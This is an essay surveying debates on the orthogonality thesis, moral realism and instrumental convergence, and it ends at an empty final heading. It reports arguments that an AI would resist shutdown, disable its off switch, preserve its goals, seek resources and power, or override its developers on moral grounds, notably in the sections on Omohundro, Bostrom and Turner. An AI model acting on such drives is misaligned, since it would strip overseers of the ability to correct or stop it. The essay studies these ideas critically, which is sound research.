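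*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo". When challenged, they defend the modest claim that hostile goals are possible, but then reason as though such goals were likely. According to the essay, this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI and may lead people to prioritize AI work too highly. The charge does not fit Armstrong, who expects the first AI designers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals. For them, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

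Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This was a natural claim in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand, but it looks doubtful for today's language models. These models get their general abilities from human writing, and their developers can't directly write in a single permanent goal. That doesn't make humane goals easy to build in, since developers can't write those in directly either.

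Some writers rely too heavily on the orthogonality thesis. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues that wisdom must be separate from intelligence, because otherwise the thesis would be false. But anyone who thinks that enough intelligence brings wisdom will say the thesis *is* false, so this argument should not persuade them. Chang is more persuasive in observing that language models have become much more capable in three years, yet still flatter their users and make things up. Greater capability has not cured these faults so far, though far greater capability might.

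### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that the thesis is true in one sense but deny that it supports fears about superintelligence. They reconstruct the case for danger from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it, to escape human control, whereas the intelligence that can go with any goal is merely instrumental, a skill at reaching goals it has been given.

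Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill all humans. They don't expect it to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can think far enough beyond the game to plan a bank robbery couldn't also question its goal.

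The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would need a standard for deciding whether to change them, and that while it deliberates, its standard is still its current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping the goal it has.

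A paperclip maximiser could even change its final goal while reasoning only about paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the maximiser and offers it a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it meets. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once because doing so leads to more paperclips than refusing would.

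Häggström responds to the claim that AlphaGo+++ can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a proposition and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. Similarly, if "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and the machine is right to think so. This argument assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, and Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning is somewhat circular if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

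The general's decision fits his account fairly well. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she drops a narrower goal to serve a wider one. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, who presumably cares more about the child than about winning. Neither person steps outside all of their goals at once. An AI that wanted only to win at Go would have no wider goal that could lead it to give up winning.

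Häggström is less persuasive about people. He suggests that humans revise their life goals because they are confused about what their goals are, and that a superintelligence would have no such confusion. This assumes that a superintelligence would have a single, clear final goal. One that had absorbed many partly conflicting aims might revise them much as people do. The two-senses objection therefore does not rule out agents like the paperclip maximiser, but it gives us reason not to assume that every superintelligence would be so single-minded.

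Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. An AI's final goal could shift as the AI thinks and changes, and eventually settle on one of a limited number of goals. This position falls between the view that the AI could settle on almost any goal and the view that all sufficiently intelligent minds would agree on a single morality. If it is right, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and their task would be to start the AI close to a good goal among those few.

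Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong, and that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage even if it never became a superintelligence.

### Heylighen and the frame problem

Heylighen objects to the thesis for a different reason. He argues that an intelligence separated from values would not work at all, because it would face what AI researchers call the frame problem. Any real situation offers more courses of action than an agent could examine, and a neutral list of facts doesn't show which actions are relevant. Even in chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

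He argues that animals cope because their values filter what they notice. A bat's echolocation, for example, sorts whatever is ahead into prey, obstacles and free space. Language models cope because they have learned which continuations of a text are plausible from texts written by people with values. He therefore thinks a language model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it were chemically suitable.

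Heylighen is surely right that nobody can be intelligent by checking everything, but his examples show only that a mind needs some values to pick out what matters. They don't show that those values must be human. A bat's sense of relevance serves the bat, and the bacterium in another of his examples swims towards food and away from poison without giving any weight to people. A paperclip maximiser would have to learn to notice iron ore, electricity prices and safety inspectors and to ignore birdsong, and it could learn this from how each affects the number of paperclips.

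Chess is a better test than Heylighen allows. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game from its rules by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It learned which moves deserved attention, examined only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and still beat the strongest conventional chess program of the time. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi. In each game, AlphaZero learned what was relevant from the goal of winning. Heylighen could fairly reply that board games have fixed rules and a clear result, and that nobody has produced a general-purpose AI by this method alone. But that is evidence about the AI people currently know how to build, not about the wider range of possible agents.

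Heylighen also doubts that an agent with one rigid goal could be flexible enough to take over the world. He writes that it would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, sunspots, burrowing rodents and so on without end to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. No agent could do this, but factory managers don't do it either. They deal with the most likely problems and improvise when others come up. An AI that did the same much better than people would be formidable even if it were far from perfect.

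He nearly concedes the point when he warns against giving AI agents the ability to replicate. Copies that varied and competed might evolve values that conflict with human ones, and their intelligence would make them far more dangerous than an ordinary computer virus. Such an agent would have solved the frame problem and would have its own values.

Heylighen's argument works better for language models. A system that learns about the world from human writing may well pick up human values at the same time. But knowing what people value is different from sharing those values. Heylighen says that a model given the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is" is practically certain not to add "OK". If the speaker is a warlord in a novel, however, "OK" becomes quite a plausible next word. Which words are plausible depends on whose speech the model is continuing, so plausibility alone doesn't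 determine which values will guide the model when it acts.

### Neither dominance nor kindness

If the thesis holds even in Armstrong's weaker form, getting better at chess, then at law, and then at running companies does not by itself make a system want rank or offspring. LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right about this. But greater ability does not by itself make the system care about anyone either. A caring superintelligent system and a cruel one might score the same on every test of ability.

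Pinker relies on the separation between intelligence and final goals when he argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate, but he abandons it when he calls the paperclip maximiser stupid.

Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will be domineering or benevolent therefore has to name a cause other than its intelligence, such as how people trained it or competition among AI systems. Intelligence alone would make an agent kind only if there were moral facts that every highly intelligent agent would inevitably discover and act on.

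## Whether a superintelligence would reason its way to moral concern

People who expect a superintelligence to be kind because it is wise usually assume that there are moral facts, and that a clever enough mind would find and obey them. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is wrong is moved not to do it.
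4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

Moral realism is the claim that such truths exist. A realist thinks torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, just as 17 would still be prime if nobody had ever counted that far. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to theorems, which a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial could all prove. She thinks the existence of moral truths would give humans and AI only "a decent chance" of agreeing about morality, because what those truths are and how anyone discovers them are open questions.

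The claim that moral knowledge moves people is a form of motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least some motivation to act on it. On this view, somebody who sincerely thinks stealing is wrong must be at least slightly reluctant to steal. Externalists deny that the judgement and the motivation necessarily go together. They can accept that most people who think stealing is wrong would rather not steal, but they attribute that reluctance to something else, such as sympathy or upbringing.

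Anti-realists reject the argument because they think there are no moral truths to find, moral sceptics because they think nobody could know them, and externalists because they think an agent could know them and not care. Häggström calls the combination of claims that the argument needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts that it holds. He imagines a superintelligent Go-playing program that works out that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments. This might well not deter the program, because it cares about Go. Internalism as he defines it is stronger than the usual version, since it says that moral knowledge *compels* an agent to act. The argument needs something that strong, because a superintelligence that was only slightly reluctant to kill people might kill them anyway.

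Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Each premise therefore has substantial support, but only a minority of specialists seem to hold both.

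### Hume, Kant and a "morality explosion"

The dispute about motivation goes back to the eighteenth century. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes two sides. Followers of Hume hold that learning more about the world may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Followers of Kant hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. One reader objected that this misreads Kant, whose moral law is purely formal and doesn't direct anybody towards a particular end. If so, two perfectly rational agents could both obey Kant's law and still want very different things.

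In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers applied the dispute to AI. Suppose AI systems design more intelligent successors, which design still more intelligent ones, a process called an intelligence explosion. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, then a morality explosion would accompany the intelligence explosion.

Chalmers leans towards Hume and points out several gaps in this argument. An agent might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality. Even if an agent's values depend on its intelligence, they needn't become more moral as it becomes more intelligent. The Kantian view also has a drawback for designers, since a sufficiently intelligent system might reject as irrational whatever values they gave it.

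### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A superintelligence would plausibly be good at ethics as a subject. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that it could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Dung accepts that it might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers. But he points out that the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's final goals, and an agent that wants only paperclips has no motive to act on its answers to moral questions.

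Internalists appear to have a reply, since they think that a moral judgement brings a motive with it. Dung grants them a strong version of this view but argues that it offers no comfort. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives sound advice about cruelty but feels no reluctance to be cruel. Strong internalists don't usually deny that there could be such a professor, but they say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps by "wrong" she means only "what other people call wrong". By the same reasoning, they would say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

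His reply challenges the argument whether or not knowing moral truths requires caring about them. If it doesn't, knowing them won't make a superintelligence good. If it does, a superintelligence might never fully know them, however much ethics it has read. A Kantian can still say that the indifferent professor is making a mistake in reasoning, and that a superintelligence would not make it. But the mistake would have to be one that doesn't interfere with planning, persuading or doing science, since the professor may be very good at all three.

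Psychopaths are the usual real-life example of people who know that something is wrong and don't care, but the philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that they have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be hard to separate from learning to respond to its other features. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would tend to become morally sensitive too, and nobody could easily remove that sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton claims only that this might be the normal result, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung again replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. Psychologists disagree about how well psychopaths understand moral rules, and psychopaths have human brains, so they are weak evidence about AI for either side.

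Dung draws his own evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, including the score in a trivial video game. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could produce them, a superintelligence's abilities would limit, to some extent, which goals it could have.

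A superintelligence that cared about others might stop caring, since it could presumably rewrite itself. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and faced no risk of punishment. She thinks an AI could refuse its own version of the pill if it truly identified with its moral values and people gave it rights instead of forcing those values on it. This seems right about agents that already care. But a psychopath would have the same sort of reason to refuse a compassion pill, just as Häggström's paperclip maximiser refuses to start caring about ecosystems. The thought experiment helps explain how an AI might keep good values, but not how it would get them.

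### Starting from less than moral truth

The philosopher Peter Singer gives a more modest account of how reason can improve people in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with the concern for relatives and trading partners that evolution gave our ancestors. Once people could talk, they had to defend their conduct to the rest of the group. "Because it suits me" doesn't persuade anybody else, so they needed reasons that others could accept, which meant treating one member's interests as no more important than another's. The same reasoning then makes the border of the group look arbitrary, because it gives no clear reason why a stranger's hunger should count for less. Sekatskaya describes the circle of moral concern as growing from the tribe to all of humanity, then to animals, and potentially to digital minds.

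This account doesn't depend on moral realism. In *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer says that you need not believe in objective morality to hate that people somewhere are being tortured, and that he could appeal to the concern you already have. But the account does require some existing concern for others, or at least a need to justify oneself to them. Reason widens a person's concern by showing that there is no good ground for caring about some beings and not the rest. An AI that cared about nobody could agree that the distinction is arbitrary and still care about nobody.

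The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without that initial concern. His "Principle of Generic Consistency", which Armstrong mentions among the arguments he opposes, says that every agent must respect every other agent's rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth reasons that any agent needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it contradicts itself unless it grants the same right to all agents. The step from needing something to claiming a *right* to it is doubtful. An AI that needs electricity can try to get some without thinking that others have a duty to supply it.

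Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three other possibilities: kindness might be useful to an AI, an early kind disposition might last, or the AI might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately create the conditions for it.

### Petersen's case for a superethical machine

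*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) is the most detailed argument that a superintelligence would probably be ethical. Petersen begins by pointing out that most goals are vague. The goal "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because the AI has used up all the paper and people. Programmers couldn't write down every answer in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

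Petersen proposes that an AI could learn its final goal by using coherence as its standard of correctness, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together. The difficulty is that any standard the AI used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. He thinks coherence avoids this because it has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

An agent also has to be coherent over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, whose character Hortense has the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit imagined. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. To avoid this kind of conflict with itself, an agent must be able to count on its future selves.

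For software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so Petersen thinks a coherent AI would plan with all its successors in mind. It would also see that it is a successor of the people who built it, and would interpret its goal as they meant it. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals grew out of other people's, so the AI would end up trying to fit everyone's goals together, which to Petersen is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

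The step back to the designers seems the weakest. An agent has to think about its successors because they will carry out its plans or wreck them, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' aims. A woman who knows that her parents raised her to run the family shop can become a dentist without incoherence. Petersen also treats learning a final goal as a kind of reasoning about it. Today's language models do learn complicated goals instead of having them written in, but much of this learning happens while a training process adjusts them from outside, which doesn't require them to reflect on those goals.

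Petersen admits that his argument does not cover an AI with a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn, such as making as many paperclips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His summary of the argument has six steps, and if each were independently 82% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true would be about 30%.

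### The human record

Many people seem to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, people rated an AI that was about as capable as current models, then read about a breakthrough. Those who read that the AI had rapidly become more intelligent then rated it as more moral, but also as more dangerous. Myers and Everett acknowledge that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety work, which might not keep pace with capability.

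The evidence on whether clever people are more moral is mixed. Dung, in a short summary also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong's opposing examples include the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither list is a proper sample. Many leading scientists of the time were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so their opposition to the Nazis is weak evidence of how intelligence affects a person's morals.

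Animals are a harder case for the view that knowledge brings concern. Over the past century, scientists have learned far more about animal minds, yet people have also built farms that confine animals on a scale that was impossible before. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, the campaigner Brian Kateman writes that the United States holds billions of animals in conditions that deny their basic needs. He adds that large meat and fish producers are now testing AI systems that feed and monitor animals and control them with sounds or electric shocks. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks Singer why he has failed to stop people treating animals so badly, and Singer replies that it is "harder than I thought it might be."

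Singer's defenders can cite the abolition of slavery as a case where the circle of moral concern widened, and can blame the treatment of animals on appetite and habit. A superintelligence would presumably not crave meat, but it might also lack the sympathy that leads some people to stop eating it. Human history does show that creatures can know a great deal about suffering, and have some sympathy for those who suffer, yet still cause it on an enormous scale.

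### What a moral superintelligence might do with us

Even if the hopeful argument succeeds and a superintelligence would do what is right, that might not be good for humans. Sekatskaya points out that an AI that discovered the moral truth would have a duty to disobey any human instructions that conflicted with that truth. Such an AI would be moral but not aligned with its developers. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold say that we want machines to be ethically superhuman for safety's sake, and then ask whether AI would end up policing human values.

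*Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* quotes a passage showing that Singer accepts the principle of equal consideration of similar interests, under which a given amount of pain matters equally whether a person or a rat feels it. Suppose an experiment would spare 1,000 people a week of pain each but cause 50,000 rats a day of equally bad pain each. It would prevent 7,000 days of pain but cause 50,000, so an impartial agent would forbid it unless other considerations outweighed the difference. If the agent concluded that the rats' pain was only a tenth as intense, their total would be equivalent to 5,000 days, and it would allow the experiment.

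In a podcast that Kateman quotes, Singer says that a benevolent superintelligence would take our interests into account even if we didn't control it. Our interests might sometimes lose out to those of animals or AI, "but that would still be a good outcome, I think". Kateman agrees, and says such an AI might, for example, close zoos, ban animal testing or destroy some ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. According to Big Think's *The unexpected impact of AI on animals*, Singer also believes that AI should not serve human interests alone.

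Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI Speciesism* (2025) ridicules Singer's complaint that language models absorb a bias against animals, for instance by treating them as property, and replies that the models are describing the position of animals accurately. That reply addresses how models describe animals, but not how much an animal's pain should count. A stronger objection is that the true morality might not be impartial. Most people think parents should put their own children first, and a moral realist could hold that humans have special duties to one another. But those duties would not obviously bind an AI, which might have special duties to other AIs.

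The stakes are highest if the true moral theory is a kind of utilitarianism on which only pleasure matters. Häggström discusses Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom proposed a compromise for designers who could still choose the AI's values, in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and convert nearly everything else. Dung accepts that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Many people would take this conclusion as evidence that the theory is false.

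*What might superintelligences value?* adds that trying to build a friendly AI could backfire. To look after us reliably, an AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have hopes, pains and relationships. That would make it the kind of rational agent whose values converge if Kant was right. Those values might converge on some cosmic purpose in which humans do not matter. The AI would then reluctantly put that purpose ahead of us, and we might end up worse off than if we had left it to its own desires. This argument is very speculative, but so is the assumption that a superintelligence's moral discoveries will suit us.

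### Could reason lead to an ethic of strength?

The hopeful argument doesn't specify what the moral truths are, so they might in principle favour the strong. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the character Callicles says nature shows that it is just for the stronger to have more than the weaker, and he points to animals and conquering states as examples. A superintelligence that agreed with him would think itself entitled to rule us.

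Callicles argues from what the strong do to what they *ought* to do. Hume warned against such steps, and this one needs a further premise, such as that whoever wins deserves to win, or that strength determines how much a being's interests matter. Knowing more about evolution or war would not supply that premise. The related claim that more intelligent beings matter more also needs a separate premise.

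But reason may not rule out such a premise. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering in the world as possible could be thoroughly coherent. An AI that admired strength could presumably be coherent too, but it would have to accept that a stronger AI is allowed to enslave it, and that people did nothing wrong in switching off its predecessors while they still had the power. If it made an exception for itself, it would be selfish, and its ethic would not justify the exception. An AI might also pick up the premise from human writers, who have defended conquest in these terms for thousands of years, but then it would have learned the ethic from us rather than reasoned its way to it.

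## Why an agent without competitive drives may still seek resources

An AI that inherited no rivalry from evolution and learned no ethic of strength from human books could still compete with people for electricity, money and computers, because these things help with almost any task. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, an AI could cause harm even if its goal is harmless.

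### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opens his paper on "basic AI drives" with a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take great care, he argues, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for the harm to other people. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

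He assumes only that the robot picks the actions that lead to the most wins. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power would help it play better, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that it could spend money on chess books and tutors. A better algorithm would bring more wins in every future game, so the robot has a reason to improve itself. If it came to prefer draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so it also has a reason to protect its current goal.

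Omohundro also expects such a system to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such a person, and a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would fix weaknesses like this in advance if the repair didn't take too many resources. He doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it, because a capable system would treat the ban as another obstacle to its goal.

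A robot can have a reason to avoid being turned off without enjoying existence. Another Scientific American article gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is off. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that somebody will turn it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee. If disabling the switch would raise that to 99%, the robot will disable the switch. But if people would probably notice and stop it, lowering its chance to 80%, it will leave the switch alone. Its reason to protect itself depends on whether doing so helps deliver the coffee, unlike an animal's fear of death.

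### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom turned this reasoning into a general thesis in 2012. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five and noted exceptions to most of them.

Self-preservation comes first because an agent can usually do more for a goal about the future if it still exists. It loses this reason to survive if something else would achieve the goal better. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to make way for the stronger.

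The next instrumental goal on Bostrom's list is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. He thinks it matters more than survival to software that can copy itself, since a copy with the same goal is as good as the original. People do sometimes change their own goals knowingly, as when a couple who don't much like children decide to have one and expect to love it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that has dropped a goal indeed isn't failing to serve any goal it still has. But before the change, an agent like Häggström's paperclip maximiser seems to have some reason to prevent it.

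An agent also has reasons to become more intelligent and better informed, but only as long as the gain is worth the resources it takes. Bostrom illustrates this limit with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology is also useful, because it lets the agent produce more of what it wants from the same materials. Whether a technology is better depends on whose goals it is judged by. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, may have judged their own interests correctly.

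People often accumulate wealth for status or mates. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still have reason to acquire resources, because it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backups and defences. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check and recheck that it had made 32.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the paperclip example works only if checking uses up nothing the AI cares about. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance of error to a tenth. The first check raises its probability of success by 0.9 percentage points and the second by only 0.09. If the AI dislikes making a check as much as it dislikes a 0.1-point fall in that probability, it will check once and stop. An AI with a limited goal and even a slight dislike of waste might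 therefore seek only modest resources. Bostrom adds that accumulating resources may not be worthwhile for agents without easy ways to gather and use them, and that equally powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

### A theorem about staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, while Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. They ask how many of the possible reward functions would make a given action the best one, rather than what one particular AI would do.

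Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to a single outcome, Off, or stay on and choose between three other outcomes, A, B and C. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, each has a one in four chance of being the agent's favourite. The favourite will therefore be A, B or C in three cases out of four, and in those cases the agent should stay on. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be the best choice in 99% of cases.

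The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes Off the best outcome, swapping the rewards for Off and A makes staying on best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, and swapping the reward for Off with those for B and C produces more such counterparts.

Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position on average across many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Off is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of A, B and C is worth 0.75. An agent that stays on therefore has more power in this sense. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, so staying alive is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

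The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would have no general tendency to keep its options open, since one next state is as likely as another to be its favourite. The theorem also describes perfect planners in simple, fully visible worlds, and real AI systems don't fit that description. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved this. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

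### When goals are not random and power is not free

The result in the small case depends on all 24 orderings being equally likely, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. If they trained AIs so that nine out of ten ranked Off first whenever people asked them to shut down, staying on would be best for only one in ten, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They reply that it may be hard to find goals that don't create a harmful incentive to seek power.

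The number of outcomes also depends partly on how we describe the situation. If A, B and C are three ways of making the same cup of tea, and the agent likes them equally, there are only two outcomes to compare, and staying on is best half the time.

In the small case, staying on is free as well. In reality an agent that resisted shutdown might have to fight its operators, lose their custom or waste energy. Suppose this costs it an amount c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the outcomes, and that the four values are independent of each other. The probability that staying on is still best is then

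3/4 − c + c⁴/4

This is almost exactly 50% when c is 0.25 and about 27% when c is 0.5. A general tendency to keep options open can therefore disappear if doing so carries a large enough penalty.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers a superintelligent AI called Sia whose desires are random. If an action leaves Sia more choices later, more of her possible plans begin with it, which makes it more likely to begin the best one. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be the best, because a gamble is never worth more than its best possible outcome. Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in any particular decision. He does find that Sia would be somewhat biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom expected.

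Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but says that fears of catastrophe need much more support than this. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show that many AI systems would actually pursue power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An AI with slightly wrong goals, such as one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, has no obvious reason to go that far. It would have to care remarkably little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh that concern.

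Thorstad tested this on a well-known story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would consider doing this, and it said no, because its aim would be to reduce suffering. The answer shows that a language model can understand the unstated limits on an instruction, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and a real deadline, since describing good conduct is much easier than keeping to it. Still, Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an AI would be willing to take it from everyone else. Most people who could use more money have scruples about how they get it, and the danger depends on whether an AI would have scruples about how it gets power.

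Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea using a more general model than Turner and colleagues used. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. For instance, an AI might have to choose between controlling a bank and controlling a laboratory. Each offers something the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives the AI more power without knowing what it wants.

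Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about almost any outcome it liked would be better placed than one with the bank or the laboratory. The theory may therefore be more informative about a superintelligence that could realistically take control than about the limited choices of today's systems. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to put on the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because he doesn't know how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems.

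### Indifference instead of rivalry

Unlike an AI with Darwinian values, one that seeks resources only as a means to its goals harms people only when they are in its way, own something it needs or might stop it. It has no wish to hurt them, but Omohundro said in his talk that such a system doesn't particularly care whom it hurts in getting resources.

This makes it easier to deal with in some circumstances. It will give up a power station for a cheaper supply of electricity, and it will stop when its task is finished and further effort isn't worthwhile. It could even accept being shut down in favour of a better successor with the same goal, which an AI that valued its own survival for its own sake would resist. But this good behaviour lasts only while people can make cooperation the better option, as with Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi, and that could become difficult with a superintelligence.

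The difference between the two kinds of AI could also shrink over time, because instrumental reasoning could lead an AI without competitive drives to acquire something like vengefulness or honour. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent might deliberately give itself a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms it, and then reveal this desire to others as a deterrent. Retaliation would become a final goal because having that goal was useful. Bostrom similarly describes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others can safely do business with it. Either change works only if others can check what the agent's goals are.

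### Do today's systems have goals that last?

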